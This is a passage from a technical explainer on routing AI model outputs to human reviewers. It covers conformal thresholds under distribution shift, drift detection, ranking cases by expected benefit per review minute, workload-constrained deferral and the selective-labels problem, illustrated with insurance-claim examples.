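When the inputs do change, old calibration cases may still be useful in different proportions. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighting each case by how much more common inputs like it have become:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

where p_old is the density of inputs at calibration and p_new their density in use. The new input also gets a weight, along with an infinite score, because its correct answer is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the calibration cases at or below it hold a share 1 − α of the total weight. This restores the average guarantee under covariate shift, where the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

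Suppose 20 of an insurer's 1,000 labelled claims are storm claims, and storm claims then rise from 2% to 50% of incoming claims. Each labelled storm claim gets a weight of 25 and each other claim a weight of about 0.5, so the 20 storm claims carry half of the total weight. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted claims carry only about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones, so the threshold is much less certain.

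If only two of the 1,000 claims are storm claims, each gets a weight of 250, and so does a new one. The new claim then has 250 of the 1,250 total weight, or 20%. Since its score is infinite, no finite threshold can cover 90% of the weight. The set therefore includes every possible answer, and the claim goes to a reviewer, as does every other storm claim. On a day with 1,000 cases, that means 500 escalations for a team that can do 100 reviews. If the calibration density is zero for storm claims, the ratio divides by zero.

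That outcome is appropriate, because two examples can't support a 90% guarantee. If all new cases were storm claims, the method would need at least nine labelled storm claims for a finite threshold, the same minimum as ordinary calibration at this target. Weighting can change how much each labelled case counts, but it can't replace missing cases. In practice, the weights are also estimates. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* that the method requires either knowledge of both distributions or a separate sample of new inputs, which may be scarce just after a change.

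### Familiar types in unknown proportions

Wang, Bakman and colleagues avoid that requirement for a narrower kind of change, in which the types of input stay the same but their proportions differ. They train a second classifier to estimate the probability λ_k that an input belongs to type k. The threshold is the lowest q for which

Σ_k λ_k m_k(q)/(n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where m_k(q) of the n_k calibration scores for type k are at most q. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases of an easy type and 99 of a hard type, and 95 of the easy scores and 75 of the hard ones are at most 0.75. For an input with a 90% chance of being easy, the sum is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 93%, so a threshold of 0.75 is high enough for a 90% target. For an input that could equally well be either type, the sum is 85%. The threshold has to rise, and the larger set makes a review more likely.

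The test used photographs from 26 categories, combined in 100 mixtures, many dominated by a few categories. With one of the image models and a 90% target, an ordinary threshold gave an average conformal coverage of 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between mixtures. The adapted threshold gave 91.0% and cut the standard deviation to 0.9 points. Another version doesn't need to know the categories and instead uses the calibration cases most similar to the new input. It also reduced the spread, but it has no proof.

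An ordinary threshold was within about five points of its target in most mixtures, and the repair made it steadier. The proof for the first method assumes that the second classifier's probabilities are reliable in every mixture and that every new input belongs to a known type. The probabilities for the 26 known types always add up to 100%, so the classifier divides all the probability for an input of a new type among them, and the resulting threshold may suit none of them.

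### Correcting the threshold after each label

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no attempt to describe the change. It keeps a working error level α_t, uses it to build the next set, and updates it when the correct answer arrives:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and miss_t is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Starting from 10%, one miss brings it to 5.5%, a second to 1%, and a third to below zero. The next set then includes every answer. It takes nine hits to make up for one miss.

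This self-correction gives a guarantee that holds for any sequence of inputs. When the working level is below zero, the set can't miss, so the level rises. When it is above one, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −0.045 and 1.005. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

number of misses = αT + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

For a starting level of 10%, the last term lies between −18.1 and 2.9, so the sets miss the true answer between 82 and 102 times in 1,000 cases, however much the inputs change.

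But this limits only the long-run average, which can still hide failures on unfamiliar inputs. The method also adjusts only after misses, and it needs the correct answer for every case. If correct answers arrive only for the cases people review, the updates leave out confident errors, and the working level can rise while those errors accumulate.

### Testing a certified threshold in new conditions

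SHIFT-JEV, a system by Saeed and colleagues, sets a limit on the error rate among the answers it gives. It abstains on the remaining inputs, which an organisation would send to people. The system uses selective risk control to set the threshold on its risk score, but that method's guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the calibration cases. The study measured how often the error rate exceeded the limit on inputs that did not resemble those cases.

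The tests used nine changed environments, including bank questions, financial tweets, new categories, different proportions of news topics, and reworded or reordered options. With three training runs each, that made 27 tests per model. The table shows the results for Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters under a 10% limit on errors.

| Trigger | Tests over the limit, 0.6B | Tests over the limit, 4B | Automation rate, 0.6B | Automation rate, 4B |
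|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 | 5 | 43.4% | 55.5% |
| Single-answer conformal sets | 14 | 9 | 53.6% | 73.8% |
| Learned uncertainty score | 5 | 3 | 37.9% | 55.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 6 | 33.3% | 60.1% |

The learned score combines several signs of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues trained it to predict errors on familiar tasks and on two kinds of changed inputs that weren't in the test. On the smaller model, using the learned score broke the limit a third as often as using the highest probability. The conformal sets did poorly, which is not surprising because their guarantee is about how often a set contains the right answer.

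The full system adds further signals and a measure of distance, which it uses to choose each input's threshold, but these additions made little difference. Distance alone ranked errors little or no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. When the experimenters added distance to the risk score, the number of tests over the limit, summed over three limits, rose from 16 to 20 on the smaller model and from 9 to 19 on the larger. They explain that the models were often wrong on distant inputs in some environments, such as the bank questions, but not in others, such as an easy task with new categories. The models also gave confident wrong answers to exam questions that resembled familiar inputs. The experiments covered only small models and one measure of distance, but the result counts against using distance as a general substitute for the probability of error.

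Even the larger model's full system would escalate about 400 of 1,000 cases at the 10% limit, four times the review budget in the running example. At a 5% limit, the full system answered 1.4% of the changed inputs with the larger model and none with the smaller one. Most runs had too few calibration cases to show that the error rate was below 5%. More labels would help with that, but not with the bank questions and financial tweets, where even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

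The threshold also let through many questions that had no right answer. When the experimenters removed the correct option, the full system abstained on about 40% of the questions with either model and answered the rest wrongly.

### Noticing that the threshold is out of date

An operator can watch for changes in the inputs without knowing the correct answers. Saeed and colleagues fed their models streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 partly or wholly from a changed environment. One alarm added up how far each input's distance exceeded the usual level and went off when the total passed a limit. It detected 97% to 98% of complete switches to a new domain or to new categories, typically within 6 to 12 cases. Distance therefore worked well for detecting changes in the stream, even though it was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

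Distance and confidence alarms almost never detected a change in the proportions of news topics, because each article still looked familiar. Another test compared the mix of predicted answers in the last 50 cases with the usual mix. It detected 95% to 99% of complete switches, after about 36 cases, but raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams. Even in the streams with the mildest change, a quarter of the later cases came from the changed environment, so a new type of input that makes up only 5% of traffic could go unnoticed for much longer.

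Different changes leave different traces and call for different repairs:

| What changed | What an operator could check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model settings or version | Scores on a fixed set of old inputs | Rerun the labelled cases and recalibrate |
| Proportions of known types | Mix of predicted answers or types | Adapt the threshold to each input's likely type |
| How common certain inputs are, with enough labelled examples | Distribution of the inputs | Weight calibration cases by the density ratio |
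| A new type of input | Distance from reference inputs | Escalate the type until enough labelled cases exist |
| Correct answers to the same inputs | Errors in a random sample of outputs | Collect new labels and recalibrate, or use adaptive conformal inference if labels arrive quickly |

After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold. On streams of exam questions, this cut the share of streams over the 10% limit from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. The operator should investigate any sudden drop in escalations, since a lower temperature can make a model look more certain without making it more accurate.

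No alarm based on inputs and outputs can detect the last kind of change in the table. If an insurer stops covering a type of damage, the claims look the same and the model approves them with the same confidence scores as before. Only someone who checks approved claims against the new rules will find the errors. If the error rate among unreviewed outputs doubles from 5% to 10%, a random sample of about 150 has an 80% chance of revealing it. At ten random checks a day, collecting that sample takes 15 days and uses a tenth of the review budget.

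## Which cases to review under a fixed budget

When reviewers can check only 100 of 1,000 cases a day, reviewing one case means leaving another unreviewed. A new ranking rule helps only if the cases it adds are more useful to review than the ones it displaces, so a fair comparison gives the old and new rules the same budget.

Published results often don't allow that comparison. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested rules for software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina and hands doubtful pixels to a person. One rule handed over 25% of the pixels and cut the error rate among the rest by about 80%. Another handed over 12% and cut it by 55%. By the formula that relates errors caught to errors left, the first caught about 85% of the errors and the second about 60%. But the first needed twice as much human work, so these figures don't show which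 rule is better for a given amount. (A doctor also opens whole images, not single pixels.)

### Expected benefit

Ranking cases by pL, the chance of an error times its cost, assumes that reviewers fix every error they see and spend the same time on every case. Without those assumptions, the value of a review is

expected benefit per minute = p × r × L / t,

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, r the chance that a review repairs the error, L the harm the error would do, and t the time the review takes. Time matters because 100 reviews of five minutes each are really a budget of 500 minutes, and each additional minute spent on one case delays the cases behind it, as *Queue & AI* (2026) points out.

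Suppose four of the day's 1,000 cases are these insurance claims. The second column gives the chance of error implied by the model's confidence, and the third gives the error rate reviewers have found on similar claims.

| Claim | Implied chance of error | Actual error rate | Chance of repair | Cost of error | Minutes | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers give conflicting accounts | 45% | 45% | 20% | $200 | 10 | $1.80 |
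| Smudged total on an invoice | 25% | 25% | 90% | $200 | 5 | $9.00 |
| Storm damage to solar panels, a new product | 5% | 40% | 60% | $400 | 8 | $12.00 |
| Routine claim in an odd file format | 2% | 2% | 90% | $200 | 5 | $0.72 |

A reviewer with 15 minutes has time for two of the cases. Ranking by confidence selects the conflicting accounts and the invoice, with a total expected benefit of $63. If the odd file format is farthest from the training data and the solar panels come next, ranking by unfamiliarity selects those two, with a total expected benefit of about $100. Ranking by expected benefit selects the solar panels and the invoice, for a total of $141.

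Knowing that an input is unfamiliar helps here only because it lets the organisation correct its estimate of p. If the organisation believed the implied 5% for the solar panels, it would calculate a benefit of $1.50 a minute and rank them third. The odd file format is even less familiar, but the model handles it well, so reviewing it would mostly waste time.

Reviewing cases in order of benefit per minute isn't always optimal, because a reviewer can't do half a review. With ten minutes left, a six-minute case worth $60 ranks above two five-minute cases worth $45 each, but choosing it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together are worth $90. The loss is at most the benefit of the first case that doesn't fit, which is small compared with the total benefit of a whole day of short reviews.

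Reviewers can also make correct answers wrong. If they fix 80% of errors but wrongly change 3% of correct outputs, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, reviewing a case with less than about a 3.6% chance of error does more harm than good. The optimal deferral rule accounts for this by comparing the reviewer's chance of being right with the model's.

The chance of correcting a selected case depends on how it is handled. Gulati and Wunder distinguish sending an answer to a reviewer from having the model solve the problem again several times and take a majority vote. Voting helps little when the model makes the same mistake on nearly every attempt, but a person might correct the answer in a minute.

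### Errors found and errors repaired

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the chance of repair matters. They assembled 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half correct and half with a planted error. Each error was a changed number, a reversed direction, an unsupported addition, an overstated scope or a wrong conclusion.

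One ranking used only the estimated risk that an answer was wrong. The "review value" ranking multiplied that risk by two ratings of the likely kind of error, for how easy it is to correct and how severe it is. Park and colleagues set these ratings by hand. A changed number got 1.00 for ease of correction, because the source table contains the right figure, and an overstated scope got 0.09. Every review took the same time.

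The table shows the results with a 20% budget, or 144 reviews, averaged over 32 runs. The last two columns give shares of the 360 wrong answers.

| Ranking | Errors reviewed | Errors repaired | Left unreviewed | Left after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72 | 32 | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Confidence | 75 | 64 | 0.793 | 0.823 |
| Risk only | 142 | 43 | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 144 | 102 | 0.600 | 0.716 |

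With 144 reviews and 360 errors, any ranking leaves at least 60% of the errors unreviewed. The risk and review-value rankings were both at or near that limit, which explains why they nearly tied. But the review-value ranking led to more than twice as many repairs as the risk ranking. The risk ranking led to even fewer repairs than ranking by confidence, although it sent reviewers nearly twice as many errors.

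This comparison used a fixed rule in place of human reviewers. The rule counted an error as repaired if the source data determined the correction, which included every changed number but no overstated scope. In practice, a reviewer who notices an overstated claim can protect the user by narrowing it or withholding the answer. For a real queue, r should therefore be the chance that a review prevents the harm, even if the reviewer can't find the right answer.

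The review-value ranking also neglected errors rated hard to correct. In one run, it selected 56 of the 60 changed numbers and none of the 60 overstated scopes. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, it left 0.668 of the harm unreviewed, compared with 0.549 for the risk ranking. An organisation that never reviews a kind of error never finds out whether it was right to rate that kind hard to correct.

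The advantage also depends on the ratings. Raising both components of the ease-of-correction rating by 0.2 eliminated it, and rewording the answers to remove telltale phrases cut it by about half. But the advantage remained at more realistic error rates. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the share of errors left after repair was 0.541 with the review-value ranking and 0.651 with the risk ranking.

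### Searching for confident errors

Expected benefit is only as accurate as the estimate of p, which is far too low for confident errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) presents a method for finding these errors with a limited number of human labels. The method groups similar confident predictions, has people check a few from each group, and then concentrates on the groups where they find errors. Each error found earns the same reward, minus the cost of the label.

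Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that this method tends to turn up the same mistake again and again. They trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs on photographs that included no black cats, then searched for cats that it confidently labelled as dogs. The first five errors from the earlier method looked very similar, mostly striped cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld instead reward a set of errors S for how well it represents all the confident predictions:

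U = Σ_x c(x) × max_{q in S} sim(x, q),

where c(x) is the classifier's confidence about input x, and the similarity sim(x, q) falls from 1 towards 0 as x and q grow less alike. Suppose a prediction has 95% confidence and a similarity of 0.8 to an error that reviewers have already found. Another error with a similarity of 0.9 adds only 0.095 to the total for that prediction. If no known error were anywhere near it, the same discovery would add 0.855.

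On four collections of text and images, their search scored 24% to 46% higher than the earlier method and about 61% as high as a search given the location of every error. However, the scores come from their own formula, which the earlier method wasn't designed to maximise.

Whether to choose varied cases for review depends on what the organisation does with the errors it finds. If reviewers only correct individual outputs, finding the tenth mislabelled black cat is as useful as finding the first. If the organisation responds to patterns, for example by sending every black cat for human review, the first few are far more useful than the rest.

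Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore proposes searching for places where errors are more common than the model's confidence implies. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) measures this excess with the standardized discovery ratio, which is the number of errors found divided by the number expected. If reviewers check 20 outputs, each given 95% confidence by the model, they should expect one error. If they find four, the ratio is 4.

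### What reviewers are for

The right ranking also depends on what a review is meant to achieve, as content moderation shows. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoToMoD, a benchmark that trains models to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and then tests them on comments from news sites. The models sent between 0.1% and 20% of comments to simulated moderators who never made mistakes.

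A common practice is to review the comments with the highest predicted toxicity p. The alternative is to rank by uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. A comment that the model rates 98% toxic comes near the top of the first list and near the bottom of the second. Kivlichan and colleagues measure review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the model had wrong, and show that

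accuracy after review = model accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency.

With 92% accuracy, a 10% budget and an efficiency of 40%, the combined accuracy is 96%.

Ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency by 30 percentage points or more in the best cases. On Wikipedia comments, it improved the combined system more than any change of model did. With large budgets, though, ranking by toxicity was more efficient than ranking by uncertainty, and it overtook at a smaller budget on the news comments than on the Wikipedia comments.

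These results apply when the model's label takes effect without a moderator. If only a moderator can remove a comment, reviewing one that is almost certainly toxic prevents harm even if the model labeled it correctly. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest a mixed queue for such sites but didn't test one.

### Testing a swap before making it

*PairAudit* uses some of the reviews to test whether a different ranking would correct more errors. It studies intrusion detection, where a model labels network activity as an attack or as benign and can confidently mislabel a new kind of attack as benign. The usual review queue starts with the model's least confident labels.

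The second ranking is based on unusual combinations of labels. A device labelled benign is suspicious if its neighbours in the network look like attackers, but a shared server may often have such neighbours. The method therefore learns which combinations are normal for devices with similar features and ranks the rest by how improbable they are. This measures how unfamiliar the model's predictions for a device and its neighbours are, not how unfamiliar the input alone is.

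With 1,000 reviews available, the procedure works as follows:

1. It takes the 333 highest-ranked cases outside the usual queue as candidates, and the 333 cases in the queue that the second ranking finds least suspicious as possible removals.
2. It pairs each candidate with a possible removal. Reviewers check both members of 25 random pairs, which uses 50 reviews.
3. A pair counts for the swap if the model was wrong only about the candidate, and against it if the model was wrong only about the other case.
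4. If at least three pairs differ and a statistical model gives the rest of the swap at least a 95% chance of correcting more errors, reviewers check the other 308 candidates. If the chance is below 5%, they check the 308 cases from the usual queue instead. In between, they check more pairs, up to half the budget.
5. The remaining 642 reviews go to the rest of the usual queue, in its original order.

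Checking both members of 25 pairs removes 25 cases from the end of the review queue, and the results below account for this. Each test had a 10% review budget and used one kind of attack that was absent from the model's training data. The table shows the average number of errors corrected.

| Unseen attack | Reviews | Least confident first | PairAudit | Trust Score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
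| Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 201 | 188 |
| Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 | 827 |
| RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 399 | 428 |
| XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 550 | 410 |

Trust Score compares an input's distance to the nearest training example that has the predicted label with its distance to the nearest one that has a different label. Energy is a common out-of-distribution score based on the classifier's raw outputs. Each score replaced the whole queue. Trust Score did best on two of the four attacks but worse than the usual queue on the other two, and Energy did worse than the usual queue on three. Only PairAudit improved on the usual queue in all four, and deciding took an average of 5% to 7% of the budget.

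A review method can correct more errors overall while correcting fewer of a particular kind. On the RDOS attack, PairAudit corrected 461 more errors on the unseen attack but 121 fewer on familiar activity. When the unseen attack made up only 1% of cases, PairAudit still had a net gain of about 59 corrections, 20 of them on the unseen attack.

In a control test on a network of physics researchers, the usual queue corrected 1,120 errors, and making the swap without a test would have corrected 863. PairAudit rejected the swap in every run, after 66 of 1,282 reviews, and corrected 1,097. The trial reviews therefore lost 23 corrections relative to the usual queue, but avoided a swap that would have lost 257.

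Part of the gain in the four main tests may have a simpler explanation: the second ranking put everything labelled benign ahead of everything labelled an attack, because missed attacks are harmful. PairAudit beat a confidence ranking that also put benign labels first, though the study compared them on only two attacks. The experimenters chose the tasks after the fact, gave all errors the same value, and assumed that reviews take equal time and reviewers make no mistakes.

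The method also suits large budgets better than small ones. With 100 reviews a day, the first check would cover only three pairs, and all three would have to differ before the swap could go ahead. A small team would do better to combine pairs from several days before deciding.

### Several reviewers with separate limits

So far the budget has been a single number, but ten reviewers who can each take ten cases aren't interchangeable. Suppose one reviewer has a 95% chance of being right about claim A and a 90% chance on claim B, while a colleague has 90% and 60%. Each has time for one claim. If claim A goes to the first reviewer, who is better at it, and claim B goes to the colleague, they get 1.55 claims right on average. Swapping the claims raises this to 1.80.

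Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solve this problem for whole teams with a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates its own chance of being right about each case, and a second estimates each reviewer's chance. The second needs only one reviewer's decision per past case, which is what most organisations have. A solver then assigns a batch of cases so as to maximise

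Σ_i P(correct | case i, decision-maker assigned to i),

with one decision-maker per case and a limit for each reviewer. The limits apply to each batch because an even workload over a month can still hide impossible days. Managers can change them when someone is absent, without retraining the models. When errors differ in cost, training gives the costly ones more weight.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications that a fraud model had flagged. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier each took about a tenth of the cases. Across six scenarios, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 cases was 4.0 units with random assignment, 3.63 when each case went to the highest-scoring analyst who still had time, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. In another scenario, DeCCaF was no better than random assignment because its model of the analysts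 was worse than chance at ranking how likely they were to be right.

A skilled analyst may get the hardest cases under such a system and so look worse than colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some random cases, which would make evaluations fairer and provide new training data.

Later work adds learning on the job. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy gives each case x to the person or model a with the highest

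μ_a(x) − λ_a,

where μ_a(x) is the chance that a is right and λ_a is a "shadow price" for a's limited time. With one model and one reviewer, the reviewer should get the cases where their advantage over the model is largest. These aren't necessarily the cases the reviewer is best at. If the reviewer is 95% accurate on one claim and the model 93%, and on another they are 75% and 50% accurate, the second claim should go to the reviewer. If the hundredth-largest advantage of the day is 12 percentage points, then 12 points is the price of a review.

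In practice, nobody knows the penalties or the accuracies in advance. Wu and colleagues' system updates its accuracy estimates after each result and raises the penalty for assigning cases to anyone who has received more than their share. It made fewer errors than random assignment for every division of work they tested. On one data set, assigning cases in batches of 100 worked slightly better than assigning them one at a time, while very large batches slowed learning. The system received the correct answer immediately after every decision, which few organisations do.

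*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses the cost of consulting experts while training the deferral rule, but doesn't limit their workload afterwards.

### When unfamiliar cases deserve a place

Reviewers should replace cases in the low-confidence queue with unfamiliar ones as long as each swap increases the expected benefit. This means comparing the last cases in that queue with the most unfamiliar cases outside it. Suppose the 100 least confident of 1,000 outputs contain 40 errors, but only three are among the last 20 in the queue. If the 20 most unfamiliar cases outside the queue contain six errors, reviewing them instead of those last 20 raises the total to 43. Replacing all 100 could still be a mistake, because the first 80 contain 37 errors.

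Reviewing unfamiliar cases instead of familiar ones may not be worthwhile, even if the model makes twice as many errors on them. Suppose the error rate is 15% on familiar cases and 30% on unfamiliar ones. If reviewers need five minutes for a familiar case and repair 90% of the errors, they make 0.15 × 0.9 / 5 = 0.027 repairs per minute. If they need eight minutes for an unfamiliar case and repair 60% of the errors, they make 0.30 × 0.6 / 8 = 0.0225 repairs per minute. The switch is then worthwhile only if errors on unfamiliar cases do at least 20% more harm.

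A smaller version of the blind trial for distance scores can test such a split without extra reviews. Reviewers check the 80 least confident outputs as usual, plus ten random cases from the next 20 on the confidence list and ten from the 20 most unfamiliar.

Reviewers should also record how long each case took, whether they could prevent the harm and how serious it would have been. Benefit per minute will take longer to estimate than error rates, because a few very harmful errors can dominate the average. A standardized discovery ratio near 1 for the unfamiliar group means that the model's confidence already accounts for the errors there, so the organisation could rank cases by confidence and harm without measuring distance.

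A test for deciding where reviews do the most good differs from an audit of how often the system is wrong. In the simulations in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), directing human labels to the questions where they improved the estimates most matched the accuracy of dividing them evenly among the questions, with 18% to 23% fewer labels. But those labels are used to estimate averages, and the most informative cases for that purpose aren't necessarily the ones that most need correction.

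The best share of the review budget for unfamiliar cases will change over time. It may be zero in a quiet month and more than half in the week after a product launch. Once reviewers have found several errors of the same new kind, the organisation can send all similar cases to people, or stop automating them, and use the rest of the budget to look for other problems.

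## Queues, missing labels and tired reviewers

The budget calculations so far assume that reviews are instantaneous and usually correct, and that the organisation knows how often the model is wrong on each kind of case. In practice, escalated cases wait in a queue, reviewers may get worse as the day goes on, and the organisation doesn't learn the right answer to cases nobody reviews. The calculations therefore understate both the harm of an extra escalation, which lengthens the queue and can tire reviewers, and its value, since a review may be the only way to find out how well the model handles similar cases.

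### Deferring less when the queue is long

A team that can review 100 cases a day will fall behind if it receives an average of 100 a day, because cases arrive unevenly and time lost in a quiet hour doesn't come back. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and varying review times, the average number of cases waiting or under review is

u/(1 − u),

where u is the number of escalations divided by the number that reviewers could handle. At 90 escalations a day, the average is nine cases, and each spends about a tenth of a working day in the system. At 98 a day, it is 49 cases and half a day. At 100, the queue has no stable length and keeps growing.

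The harm from a review delay depends on whether the model's output takes effect before the review. If an insurer holds a claim until someone has reviewed it, the customer waits. If the output takes effect immediately, an error does damage until a reviewer corrects it. For example, a scam post that gets most of its views on the first day has done most of its harm before a team with a two-day backlog removes it.

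Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the decision to defer. Their model works as follows:

1. A question arrives. A language model answers it and gives a confidence level, such as the share of 20 attempts that produced the same answer.
2. The system either releases the answer or adds the question to a queue for an expert.
3. When an expert reaches a question, they always answer it correctly.
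4. The system pays for every wrong answer it releases, for every review, and for every round that a question spends in the queue.

The best policy defers a question when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of adding to the queue:

c_e(1 − h) > M(b).

Here c_e is the cost of an error, h is the model's accuracy at that confidence level, and M(b) is the marginal cost of sending another question to review when b are already waiting. M(b) includes the review itself and all the extra waiting that the new question causes. The system defers when h is below 1 − M(b)/c_e, which is Chow's rule with a review cost that changes with the queue. If an error costs 10 and the marginal cost is 1, the system defers below 90% accuracy. If the marginal cost rises to 4, it defers only below 60%. So a question the model has a 75% chance of getting right goes to an expert in a quiet hour,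 but in a busy one the user gets the model's answer without review.

A short queue is enough to cause that change. Suppose a review costs 0.5, each round of waiting costs another 0.5, and the expert has a 50% chance of finishing a review in any round. When no more questions are due to arrive, the marginal cost is 0.5 + 0.5 × (2b + 1), where b is the number of questions already waiting. It is 1 with an empty queue and 4 with three questions waiting. Earlier in the day it is at least as high, because a new question can also delay those that join behind it.

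When experts work faster, it is worth deferring more questions to them. In one of Saketos and colleagues' simulations, increasing the chance of finishing a review in each round from 20% to 80% raised the average accuracy threshold from 27% to 76% and the share of questions answered correctly from 77% to 96%.

The closest earlier work is *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), which considers social media posts. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review if the expected loss from leaving it to the model, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting for review.

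Posts that are clearly beneficial on average can have a higher expected loss than borderline ones. Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1 unit of good. They are neutral on average, and leaving them all up has an expected loss of 0.5 per post. Of another type, a tenth do 20 units of harm and the rest do 5 units of good. These average 2.5 units of good, but leaving them all up has an expected loss of 2 per post, so they deserve review more. A trigger based only on average harm would choose the first type.

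Under Lykouris and Weng's assumptions, leaving every post to the model or sending every post to people can cause excess losses that grow in proportion to how long a post stays relevant. With their rule, the losses grow with the square root of that time, so they double when posts stay relevant four times as long. Lykouris and Weng measure these losses against a policy whose reviews happen immediately. Saketos and colleagues use a more realistic comparison, the best policy that faces the same queue.

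### Accepting a type of case and learning nothing more about it

The deferral rule requires the model's accuracy, h, which the system can estimate only from questions that experts have answered. When the system releases an answer, it receives no label showing whether the answer was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make an early mistake permanent.

Suppose the model gets 70% of storm claims right, and the rule should defer any type of claim on which the model's accuracy is below 80%. Reviewers check five storm claims and find that the model got all five right, which has a 17% chance of happening. A system that relies on the average now estimates 100% accuracy and accepts the model's answer on every storm claim. Reviewers label no more storm claims, so the estimate stays at 100% even though 30% of the model's answers are wrong.

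Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by acting on a lower confidence bound, the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the labels so far. With n labels and an observed accuracy ĥ, the bound is the smallest q for which

n × [ĥ ln(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) ln((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T,

where T is the total number of rounds. For 100,000 rounds, the right side is about 14. Five correct answers out of five then give a bound of only 6%, so storm claims keep going to reviewers. The bound would not reach 80% until the model had got 63 in a row right, which is practically impossible at 70% accuracy. This caution has a price. If the model were right 95% of the time, it would still take about 150 reviews before the system accepted storm claims, or a day and a half of work for a team that reviews 100 cases a day.

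Regret is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows every accuracy from the start. With K confidence levels and T questions, KL-PBD's regret grows no faster than √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore roughly doubles this bound, and regret per question approaches zero. If every accuracy that matters to a decision is at least γ away from the threshold, regret grows as (K log T)/γ. Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

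They tested the algorithm on three sets of questions, using the known answers in place of experts. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The queue held at most eight questions, and the simulated expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. The table shows the average regret over 100,000 questions with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

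| Policy | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (KL-PBD) | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Less cautious lower bound (KL-PBD+) | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average of the labels | 425 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence taken at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Lower bound, ignoring the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Ignoring the queue did little harm in school mathematics, where the model was right about 95% of the time and the queue was nearly always empty. It was the most harmful mistake on the other two collections. Treating the model's confidence as accurate worked fairly well in competition mathematics, where it even beat KL-PBD. It failed on the medical questions, where the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 attempts agreed.

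Results for the plain average depended heavily on luck. With a smaller model on competition mathematics, regret ranged from 11 in the best of 100 runs to 10,658 in the worst. The runs that deferred least tended to have the highest regret, as expected when early good luck stops new labels from coming in.

These tests grouped questions only by confidence. If the model is confident and wrong about a rare new type of claim, the system pools those claims with familiar ones at the same confidence level, and their few labels hardly affect the estimate. An organisation could split each level into familiar and unfamiliar inputs, since the theory works for any grouping. This would double the number of groups, which raises the worst-case regret by about 40%.

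The lower bound also protects only against a lucky early run of correct answers. Once the bound is above the threshold, the system accepts that type of case without review, so it gets no more labels and can't detect a later drop in the model's accuracy. The theory assumes that accuracy doesn't change. KL-PBD+ partly avoids this problem because its bound falls as unreviewed cases accumulate, so it occasionally sends another case for review. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts whose labels would improve future decisions. Reviewers see these posts first, but the queue holds only one at a time, so that collecting labels doesn't take up all of the reviewers' time.

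### What a random audit adds

In a random audit, people check some of the accepted cases regardless of their scores. This produces labels for types of case that the trigger no longer escalates.

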